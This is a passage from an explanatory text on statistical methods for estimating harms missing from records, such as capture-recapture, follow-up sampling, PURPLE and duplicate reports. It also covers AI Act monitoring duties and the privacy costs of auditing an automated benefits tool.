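The sample has to be random, because interviewers who chose the 200 people easiest to find would probably miss the same kind of people again. Random follow-up also limits the cost, which is why statistical agencies still use it. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey twice restricted its telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample.

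In practice, some people won't answer the door either. Suppose the interviewers reach 140 of the 200, and 20 of those report a wrongful stop. The rate in the follow-up sample is 10% if none of the other 60 was harmed and 40% if all of them were. Ignoring sampling error, the rural rate then lies between 9.8% and 37.1%, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.8% and 91.5% before the follow-up. So even an incomplete follow-up can narrow the range considerably without any assumption about the people who never answered.

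### Overlapping lists

Some monitors have no survey, only lists of people known to have suffered harm. Capture-recapture uses the number of people who are on both of two lists to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists have long used it to count animals.

Suppose the agency's monitors have a list of wrongful stops from tribunals and another from a debt charity.

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
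| Names on the tribunal list | 200 | 20 |
| Names on the charity's list | 80 | 15 |
| Names on both | 40 | 5 |
| Estimated wrongful stops | 400 | 60 |
| True number | 400 | 300 |

In the city, half the people on the charity's list are also on the tribunal list. If the tribunals also dealt with half of everyone else who was harmed, their 200 names are half the total:

total = tribunal list × charity list / names on both = 200 × 80 / 40 = 400

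The same formula gives 60 for the countryside, a fifth of the true number. This would happen if 60 of the 300 harmed rural claimants lived in a market town with a charity office and a bus to the tribunal, and the other 240 lived in villages with neither. Among the 60, a third go to the tribunal and a quarter to the charity, independently, so 5 do both. The formula gives the correct number of people who could have appeared on the lists, but that number excludes all 240 villagers.

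An estimate of 60 rural claimants is double the 30 named across the two lists, but it puts the rural rate at only 3%, compared with 5% in the city. The monitors would still conclude that the tool treats city claimants worse.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out four assumptions behind the formula. The population must stay the same between lists, everyone must have the same nonzero chance of appearing, appearing on one list must not affect appearing on the other, and the analyst must match the names correctly. The rural example violates the assumption that everyone has the same chance of appearing.

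Violations of the other assumptions can make the estimate too high or too low. If the charity helps its clients to appeal, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the charity settles cases before they reach a tribunal, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If record matching misses 4 of the 40 shared city names, the estimate rises from 400 to 444.

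### Counting deaths in conflicts

Human rights researchers often use capture-recapture to estimate death tolls, because several organisations may keep incomplete lists during a war. In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, Price and Ball (2014) describe a common cause of uneven recording that they call event size bias. A market bombing has many witnesses and attracts journalists, but if someone kills one person at night and hides the body, the family may be too afraid to report it.

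Price and Ball compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four show a peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show very little violence before or after it, while the fourth shows killings rising for a year beforehand. An analyst without the fourth list would have taken the massacre for an isolated event. Price and Ball don't conclude that the fourth list is right, because nobody can tell from the lists how many killings it missed.

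For Iraq, Price and Ball cite a comparison between US military records and Iraq Body Count, a largely media-based database. Of the events that killed at least 20 people, 94.1% appeared in both, compared with 17.4% of single killings. Part of this gap may come from matching, because it is easier to recognise a large bombing in two databases than one of several shootings in the same city. But Price and Ball found a similar pattern within Iraq Body Count, where larger events had more sources and almost no single killings had three or more. They warn that collecting more data can amplify the bias when the new sources cover the same events as the old ones.

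Capture-recapture can underestimate the number of events when large events are more likely to be recorded than small ones. Suppose there are 100 large attacks and 900 single killings, and each of two independent lists includes 90% of the large attacks and 10% of the single killings. Each list then has 180 events, and 90 events are on both. The formula gives 180 × 180 / 90 = 360 events, when there were 1,000. If the analyst separates the events by size, the formula gives the correct totals of 100 large attacks (90 × 90 / 81) and 900 single killings (90 × 90 / 9).

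Separating cases in this way works only if the analyst has recorded the characteristic that matters and there is some overlap between the lists in every category. It couldn't correct the rural estimate, because the lists contain no villagers.

Price and Ball still prefer capture-recapture with several lists (which they call multiple systems estimation) to reading patterns directly from raw counts. Comparing raw counts for two months also requires an assumption, usually unstated, that the lists covered the same share of killings in both months.

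A third list allows a weaker assumption than independence. The standard estimate of the number of people on no list is:

n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃ / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃)

Here n₁ is the number of people on the first list only, n₁₂ the number on the first and second but not the third, and so on. If each of the seven combinations contains 10 people, the formula adds 10 who are on no list. Any two lists may now depend on each other, for example because the charity refers clients to the tribunal. The formula assumes only that there is no further interaction involving all three lists, and the data can't be used to test that assumption. More lists don't necessarily make errors easier to predict. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012), in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, found that the effects of dependence between lists, or of some people being easier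 to record, don't carry over clearly from two lists to more than three.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. Some records lacked demographic details, which the analysis needs because the chance of appearing on a list varies between people. Earlier work typically filled in missing details before estimating the total. The new method instead assumes that details are missing at random, given the information that is always available. It puts the total at 59,441 deaths (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official count but about 10% below previous estimates. The interval accounts only for chance variation under the method's assumptions, so it leaves out the possibility that some families had no way of getting a death onto any of the lists.

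*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) is more explicit about the likely direction of its error. It estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of deaths on the route and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, which implies that the missing incidents involved fewer deaths on average than the recorded ones. If news media repeat other sources' reports, the sources' lists overlap too much and the estimate of hidden deaths is too low.

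An analyst can also vary the assumption and publish the results. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, provide a way to do this and apply it to the armed conflict in Peru. Readers can then see how much dependence between the lists would change a conclusion.

### Comparing groups without knowing the total

A monitor can sometimes find out which group suffers more harm without knowing the total for either. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, developed a method called PURPLE that estimates only the ratio between groups' rates, using characteristics associated with harm, such as a patient's symptoms.

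Suppose irregular earnings make a wrongful stop more likely. Only 5% of city claimants have irregular earnings, compared with 55% of rural claimants. The monitors' records contain the following rates:

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded wrongful stops among people with irregular earnings | 14.4% | 2.4% |
| Recorded wrongful stops among people with regular earnings | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Within each group, people with irregular earnings have six times the recorded rate of people with regular earnings. If earnings affect the risk in the same way everywhere, we can call the risk 1 for regular earnings and 6 for irregular earnings. The average risk is then 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25 in the city and 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.75 in the countryside. The true ratio of countryside to city risk is therefore 3, although city claimants appear to fare worse in the records. The calculation gives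 only the ratio, so the actual rates could be, for example, 5% and 15% or 10% and 30%.

PURPLE does the same with thousands of characteristics at once. It fits a model in which a person's chance of appearing in the records is the product of two numbers:

chance of a recorded harm = chance of harm given the person's characteristics × recording probability in the person's group

The method needs three assumptions. Every recorded harm must be real. Within a group, every harmed person must have the same chance of appearing in the records. People with the same characteristics must have the same risk of harm whichever group they belong to.

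The result depends most on the last assumption. The table would look the same if the monitors recorded 60% of wrongful stops in both places and city claimants really faced six times the risk of rural claimants with similar earnings. The city's rate of harm would then be twice the countryside's, but PURPLE would still estimate that the countryside's rate was three times the city's.

Shanmugam and colleagues suggest checking whether a more flexible model fits the records better and whether the predicted chances of a recorded harm are accurate in each group. Both checks can expose a bad fit, but here the model fits perfectly under either explanation. They also consider a case where the group with more harm overall has a risk that is higher by a constant factor among people with the same characteristics. PURPLE then understates that group's relative rate. City claimants are such a group under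 the second explanation, and the understatement is large enough to reverse the order. Shanmugam and colleagues' conclusion that a group PURPLE identifies as worse off really is worse off therefore doesn't always hold.

They applied PURPLE to partner violence because doctors correctly identify only about a quarter of cases. One dataset covered 293,297 visits to a Boston-area emergency department, and the other covered 33.1 million emergency visits across the US in 2019. The analysis included only women aged 18 or over, because symptoms may indicate something different in men and children.

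Women on Medicaid had 2.44 times the rate of partner violence of other women in the national data and 2.65 times in Boston. White women had 0.82 times the rate of non-white women in the national data, but the Boston figures on race were too noisy to confirm this. Women from the poorest quarter of areas had 1.16 times the rate of all other women, and those from the richest quarter had 0.87 times. The diagnoses alone showed no consistent relationship with income, although earlier research had found that partner violence falls as income rises.

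This agreement with earlier research is encouraging. So is PURPLE's performance in simulations, where it recovered known ratios while other methods were sometimes off by a factor of more than four. But neither directly tests the estimates for real patients, because nobody knows which undiagnosed women had suffered violence. The results also cover only women who went to an emergency department.

### Duplicate reports

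When a tree falls across a street, several people may report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use these duplicates to separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. The first report shows that a problem exists. Further reports, up to the time when the city inspects it or a fixed period ends, show how quickly reports arrive:

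reporting rate = number of further reports / number of days in which they could have arrived

Suppose that in each of two districts, the reported problems stay open for a total of 1,000 days after their first reports. The first district receives 200 more reports of these problems in that time and the second receives 50, so the rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports a day per open problem. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by the rate, which is 5 days in the first district and 20 in the second.

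The rate also gives the chance that a problem is ever reported. If problems disappear by themselves after 10 days, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 10), or 86%, in the first district and 39% in the second. A city that received reports of 86 different problems in the first district and 39 in the second could infer that each had about 100.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three years of requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree is first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan, and a similar tree in Queens after 4.3 days. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to notice, the delays are 111 and 221 days. Reporting rates differed by a factor of up to about three between smaller areas. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, even after the researchers accounted for the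 type and severity of the problem. Reporting also differed widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some demographic patterns were different.

These delays don't appear in the city's response times, which start with the first report. For the most dangerous trees, the median time from the start of the problem to its repair was within 2 days in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. The parks department was considering whether to inspect more often in areas that report slowly.

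The researchers tested their estimates against storms, where they knew roughly when trees had fallen. The method may still overestimate the reporting rate for problems that nobody has reported, because it estimates that rate from problems that have had a first report, and these tend to be more visible than others of the same type.

The method is hard to apply to private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the possible reporters all know one another. A wrongly stopped payment is also a private problem. If a claimant's family complains three times, the second and third complaints show how persistent the family is, but not how many other families stayed silent. The method would be more useful for a fault that many claimants encounter separately, such as an online form that rejects valid addresses.

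When duplicates are scarce, analysts can use location instead. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) assumes that neighbouring areas tend to flood together, so an area with no reports is more likely to have unreported flooding if the areas around it reported floods. Its predictions in New York were better than those of simpler methods, but the researchers tested them against later reports, which may also be missing from areas where few people report.

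Corrections of this kind matter more when a city uses AI to decide which complaints to escalate. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes such a system for New York, measures fairness relative to the number of complaints from each area. The paper acknowledges that this measure reflects differences in reporting unless the city corrects for them first, and cites the duplicate-report method as a way to do so.

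### Checking coverage against an outside list

A coverage check compares the monitor's data with a more complete list from another source. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, used one to test data from the company SafeGraph on the movements of about 47 million mobile devices. The data had informed COVID-19 policy in the US. SafeGraph had compared where the devices' owners lived with the census and found its data well sampled. That comparison relied on the assumption that the people with devices in an area resembled everyone else who lived there.

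Elections offered a better test because officials record who votes and where, along with voters' ages and often their race. Coston and colleagues examined 558 polling places in North Carolina where 539,607 people voted on election day in 2018. For each place, they took the number of devices SafeGraph detected that day and subtracted the average for the days before and after, to exclude people who were there for other reasons. They then divided the result by the number of voters to get the coverage.

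Coverage was lower at polling places with more voters over 65 and at those with more non-white voters. The researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays and found that the election-day pattern was unusual, so it didn't simply reflect ordinary traffic at those buildings. Analyzing age or race alone partly hides its effect, because non-white voters were younger on average.

They then calculated what would happen if officials distributed supplies such as masks according to SafeGraph's figures. The places with the oldest and most non-white voters would get 37% less than under a distribution based on actual voters, and those with the youngest and whitest voters would get 33% more.

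The study compares places, so it doesn't establish that older people themselves were less likely to be in the data. Places with many older voters might instead have had poor phone reception. Officials would have sent the masks to the wrong places in either case. Applying the result to other days assumes that nothing peculiar to election day distorted the counts and that the link between coverage and age or race is similar among people who don't vote. Coston and colleagues couldn't test either assumption with these data.

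For the benefits tool, suppose an ombudsman reviews a random sample of stopped payments and finds 40 wrongful stops in the city and 40 in the countryside. The monitors' records include 24 of the city cases (60%) and 4 of the rural ones (10%). Dividing the total recorded cases, 240 in the city and 30 in the countryside, by these shares gives estimates of the true totals, 400 and 300.

This is the capture-recapture formula again, and it works in the countryside this time because the ombudsman's list is a random sample of wrongful stops, so it includes villagers. If the ombudsman looked only at cases that claimants brought forward, the list would contain mostly people who also appeal, and the estimated recording probability would be too high. Even with a random sample, 4 cases out of 40 are consistent with a recording probability from about 3% to 24%, so the rural total could be as low as 130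 or above 1,000. The ombudsman would need to review more rural cases to get a useful estimate.

### When to report a range

Each method replaces missing evidence with a different assumption, so the choice depends on which assumption someone can defend.

| Method | What it adds to the records | What the records can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The size of each group | Harm doesn't affect who responds within a group |
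| Follow-up of nonrespondents | Answers from a random sample of them | People who still don't answer resemble those who do |
| Capture-recapture | A second list of harmed people | Everyone harmed could appear on a list, and the lists are independent |
| PURPLE | Characteristics associated with harm | The same characteristics mean the same risk in every group |
| Duplicate reports | The times of repeat reports | Reports are independent, and unreported problems are as noticeable as reported ones |
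| Coverage check | A more complete outside list | People on that list are as likely as others to appear in the records |

Follow-up is usually the safest choice when the agency has a list of everyone affected, because its assumption applies to fewer people as interviewers reach more of the sample. The other methods can be wrong by any amount without any sign of it in the data. For rural claimants, weighting gave 8.1% and capture-recapture gave 3%. From a difference that large, the monitors could conclude that at least one of the assumptions was wrong. Averaging the two would give 5.6%, far below the true 15%.

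Monitors can instead report how the estimate changes with the assumption. Of the 185 rural respondents, 15 were harmed. If harmed people were as likely to respond as others, the rural rate is 8.1%. If they were half as likely, it is 15%, and if they were a quarter as likely, it is 26%. The rate would fall to the city's 5% only if harmed rural claimants were about 1.7 times as likely to respond as unharmed ones. Someone who thinks wrongful stops make people harder to reach can therefore accept that the rural rate is higher than the city's without settling on a figure.

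When nobody can justify even a rough limit of this kind, it is better to report worst-case bounds. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds for findings from AI incident databases. The share of incidents missing from those databases is unknown, so the analyst has to show the bounds for several possible shares.

Bounds are also enough when every value within them would lead to the same decision. If the agency has promised to suspend the tool once wrongful stops exceed 9% in any district, the incomplete follow-up's lower bound of 9.8% would favour suspension whatever the 60 unreached people might have said. However, the follow-up's sampling error is too large to settle the matter. The agency could reduce that error by visiting more nonrespondents, but not by building a more elaborate model of the existing answers.

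## Finding people with few records, and the privacy cost

A monitor can visit people who did not answer a survey to get evidence that no file contains. It can also review randomly chosen decisions, interview people after a refusal, work through local groups, or tell everyone affected how to report a mistake. Each method reaches different people, and each creates new records about people who may have good reasons not to be recorded.

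### Reviewing a random sample of decisions

The benefits agency could pick 400 city claimants and 400 rural claimants at random and have an experienced official check each case from scratch, whether or not the tool stopped the payment. The official should find about 20 wrongful stops among the city claimants (5%) and 60 among the rural ones (15%), with margins of error of about 2 and 3 percentage points. If the agency drew all 800 from a single list, only about 160 would be rural, and the rural margin would grow to more than 5 points.

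The sample includes claimants who never appealed and those whose payments the tool wrongly continued, who have no reason to complain. If each check takes two hours, 800 checks take 1,600 hours, roughly one official's working year, compared with 20,000 hours for all 10,000 claimants. According to the UK's DWP, all Universal Credit claimants used to have their circumstances verified at a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. With 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, that would now be a huge task. DWP staff do review a random control group of requests, but the department reports the results as a measure of how well its model finds fraud.

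In a random review, an official who reads only the case file will repeat any mistakes in it, such as an income that a clerk entered incorrectly. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed some fraud findings only after it reached the claimant, so a review should include a phone call or visit. Even then, it leaves out people with no decision to review, such as those who never applied.

Claimants picked for review may also have to find old payslips, and the official may discover that they owe money. If the agency uses the sample to recover overpayments, claimants will reasonably treat a review as an investigation, and some will stop cooperating.

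### Surveys after refusal or removal

A file review can establish that a payment was wrongly stopped, but it rarely shows what happened to the claimant afterwards. The agency has to ask claimants to find out, and people who no longer receive a payment have little reason to tell the agency when they move.

US states faced this problem in the late 1990s. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash-welfare programme for families with one that had time limits and stricter work requirements, and the number of families receiving cash welfare fell sharply. Many states tried to find out what had happened to the families who left. They used surveys, whose response rates varied widely, and the quarterly earnings reports that employers file for unemployment insurance.

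A state's earnings reports don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer questions, but they leave out self-employment, cash jobs and jobs in other states, and they don't show whether a family went hungry. Survey interviewers can ask about all of this, but only if they can find the people.

The two sources can err in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 adults have left welfare, and people with jobs are easier to reach.

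| | People | Answered the survey | Had recorded earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with an employer in the state | 600 | 480 | 600 |
| Cash job, self-employment or job elsewhere | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| No job | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Employment rate | 70% | 79% | 60% |

The survey overstates employment by 9 points despite a response rate of 71%, and the earnings reports understate it by 10. Linking the two shows that 68% of the people who answered had recorded earnings, compared with 41% of those who didn't answer, a sign that the survey missed many people without jobs. Weighting the answers to correct for this lowers the estimate to 74%. The estimate is still above the true 70% because, among people with no recorded earnings, those with cash jobs were easier to find than those with no work.

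A survey of people who lost their benefits would have the same weakness. It would tend to miss people who have lost their home or phone, and it couldn't include anyone who never applied. It could still reveal evictions, debts and skipped meals that aren't in the agency's file, but interviewers would need time and repeated attempts to reach people.

### Interviews through trusted local groups

Some people who won't answer a call from the agency will talk to a food bank, a tenants' union or a church. In the earlier example of overlapping lists, 240 harmed villagers could not have appeared in the records of either the tribunal or the debt charity. A village group could reach some of them. It could also find people who were entitled to benefits but decided not to apply, so they can't appear in a sample of decisions.

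Drawing a survey sample from a larger official list doesn't fully solve this, because even a census misses people. Tucker cites an analysis of the 2020 US census, which undercounted renters by 1.5% and Black Americans by 3.3%.

The agency would have to pay the groups, train interviewers and translate questions, which could take months. The groups risk their reputation if the agency later misuses what people told them. The groups also can't reach people who belong to no group, or who avoid the local one because their neighbours run it.

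On their own, these interviews can show that a harm exists and how it happens, but not how common it is. If 30 of 50 people at a food bank had wrongly lost a payment, the monitor couldn't conclude that 60% of claimants had, because losing a payment is a reason to visit a food bank. To estimate the rate, the monitor could pick households at random and ask the group to introduce the interviewers, which keeps some of the trust without letting the group choose who takes part.

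### Notice and a simple way to report

The agency could send a letter with every decision, explaining that it used an AI tool, giving the reason for the result, and including a free phone number and a reply card. This reaches people who didn't know there was anything to challenge. Most of the cost is in staff to answer the calls. The agency will still not hear from people whose address on file is outdated, who can't read the letter, or who are afraid to reply.

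More reports don't necessarily correct a comparison between groups. Suppose the letters raise the share of wrongful stops that reach the monitors from 60% to 80% in the city and from 10% to 20% in the countryside. The measured rates become 4.0% in the city and 3.0% in the countryside, so the tool still appears to treat city claimants worse. By the ratio rule, the measured rate would correctly be higher in the countryside only if more than about 27% of wrongful stops there reached the monitors.

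The letters would be worth sending anyway, because they help claimants get their payments restored. A review or survey of a sample can't do that for people outside the sample.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment and access to essential services. Article 72 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*) requires the company that supplies such a system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources.

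A random review or a survey would fit that description, but Article 72 doesn't require either. Its stated purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis. A supplier could therefore rely on its customers' complaints and error logs and learn nothing about people who appear in neither.

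According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a supplier must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is normally due within 15 days of the supplier, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becoming aware of the incident, so the 15 days never begin if a claimant loses a flat and tells nobody. The *Pragmatic classification framework* adds that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

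*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules in July 2026. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend random reviews or follow-up surveys.

The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

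Sources disagree about whether the Omnibus also postpones the monitoring and reporting duties. It postpones parts of Chapter III of the Act, but these duties are in Articles 72 and 73, in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says that both articles have applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the later dates for incident reporting. The later dates make more practical sense, because the Omnibus also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

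The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A European benefits agency that leaves its present tool unchanged may therefore have until then to comply.

A new Article 4a, which already applies, lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to suppliers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and suppliers and users of other AI. They must show that the check is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the strict limit in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The article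 states that it creates no duty for the newly included organisations to look for bias, so an agency that doesn't want to know how its tool treats disabled claimants can leave the permission unused.

US reporting duties are narrower. The *Pragmatic classification framework* describes two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. Both apply to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. They cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system, so neither would require a company to report a wrongly stopped benefit. As of May 2026, the framework found no other jurisdiction outside the EU that requires reporting specific to AI incidents.

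Tucker wrote in December 2025 that most federal action on algorithmic fairness had come through executive orders and agency enforcement. One example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to identify shoplifters. The rules on medical-device reports and New York City's hiring audits apply to AI in those fields, but they start from events and applicants already recorded. None of these EU or US duties expressly requires anyone to look for affected people who left no record.

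### The case for staying unrecorded

Some people avoid records for good reason. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want their new address in any file that a court or a careless official could disclose. A person in debt may fear that a collector will find their new job, and a family with an undocumented member may fear deportation. An outreach worker who writes down these people's circumstances creates a new danger for them, and the resulting statistic mostly helps others.

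A promise to use the data only for monitoring may not last. Tucker describes how, in 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency was using housing-department data to look for citizens in public housing who lived with undocumented people. The aim was to exclude the whole household, including the citizens. Anyone who knows of that case has reason to distrust a survey that asks who lives in their home, even if the interviewer is sincere.

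Leaving these people out also does harm, because an agency that never learns of its mistakes about people in hiding has little reason to correct them. That is a reason to count the mistakes, but counting them doesn't always require knowing who suffered them.

Tucker proposes that regulators treat algorithmic exclusion (harm from missing data) as seriously as bias. This could encourage firms to collect data against people's wishes. Tucker replies that firms would only have to document which data are missing, and that the rules could exempt cases where someone deliberately chose to leave no data.

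The first reply is right about the formal duty but not about the incentive. If regulators judge a lender by how many applicants it can't score, the lender can improve its figures by buying more data about those applicants.

The exemption is harder to apply, because the lender has to know why the data are missing. In the earlier loan example, the model had no score for 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group B. An empty credit history looks the same whether no bank would accept the applicant or the applicant closed their accounts to hide from a former partner. Asking applicants for the reason would create a record that those in hiding wanted to avoid. If the lender doesn't ask, it can claim that all 400 chose to have no history.

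Many people also fit both descriptions. Tucker lists domestic violence survivors who use aliases among those who would benefit from attention to exclusion, yet these survivors use aliases to avoid leaving a trail. If a tenant-screening tool finds no history under a survivor's alias and the landlord turns them down, the refusal might not count as exclusion under the exemption, even though the survivor wanted the flat as much as anyone.

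A regulator could instead require firms to count every missing score without asking why it was missing, and forbid them to buy data to fill the gaps. A person would decide each application that had no score, using whatever evidence the applicant chose to provide. This would keep the count that Tucker wants and remove the need to judge anyone's motives. Firms would have to pay for the extra human decisions, which could also be biased.

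### What safeguards cost in accuracy

Sampling limits how many people a monitor has to record. If the agency reviews 400 of its 2,000 rural claimants, it creates no new files on the other 1,600. The resulting estimate has a 3-point margin of error, and estimates for smaller groups are much less certain. If 5% of rural claimants speak a minority language, the sample will contain about 20 of them and perhaps three wrongful stops, too few for a useful comparison. Sampling more of these speakers would help, but it would concentrate the privacy risk on them.

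Under **separate custody**, an independent body keeps the names and sensitive answers and gives the agency only totals. This needn't reduce accuracy if the body assigns each person a random study number at the start and uses it throughout. But if it later has to search for the same people by name in a court register, it will again make linkage errors. The agency also can't check individual answers for mistakes.

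EU law may make this arrangement difficult. An organisation that relies on Article 4a of the EU regulation can't let other parties access the sensitive data, which appears to rule out giving it to an independent custodian or auditor. The custodian could collect the answers from claimants itself, but it would need its own legal basis. Separate custody also gives little protection if a court or a new law orders the custodian to hand over the names.

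**Short retention** leaves less time for anyone to misuse the data, but it makes monitors miss harms that take longer to appear. Suppose monitors delete all names after three months, and wrongful stops lead to evictions equally often in the city and the countryside. If half the city evictions happen within three months but only 30% of the rural ones do, the measured rate will be 40% lower in the countryside. Group labels that arrive late, as in the US primary-care records, may also miss the deadline.

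Article 4a requires an organisation to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An agency that repairs its tool therefore can't use the same data a year later to check whether the repair lasted. It can keep the totals and compare them with a new sample, but the new sample adds its own sampling error.

**Anonymous reporting** protects people who would otherwise stay silent, but the monitor can't tell whether 30 reports came from 30 people or from 10 who each wrote three times. The reports also can't be matched to decisions, so nobody can verify them or use their overlap with another list to estimate how many cases are missing. A partial solution is to give each reporter a random code they can use to return and answer questions. This allows some checking without a name, although a detailed story from a small village may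 still identify its author.

In a survey, a technique called randomised response can protect people even from the interviewer. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, they answer honestly. Suppose the question is whether they stayed away from the agency for fear of immigration officers, and for 15% the true answer is yes. Half of all respondents will say yes because of the coin, and so will 15% of the other half, which makes 57.5% in total. The monitor can work backwards:

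true share = 2 × share who answered yes − 1 = 2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15

Only about a quarter of those who answered yes had stayed away out of fear, so a yes doesn't prove anything about a particular person. But the coin adds a lot of random variation. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about ±9.7 points, compared with ±3.5 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take nearly eight times as many interviews. The coin may still be worth using, because frightened people often won't answer a direct question honestly. If two thirds of those who had stayed away denied it, the direct survey's estimate would be 5% instead of 15%, and interviewing more people wouldn't correct the error.
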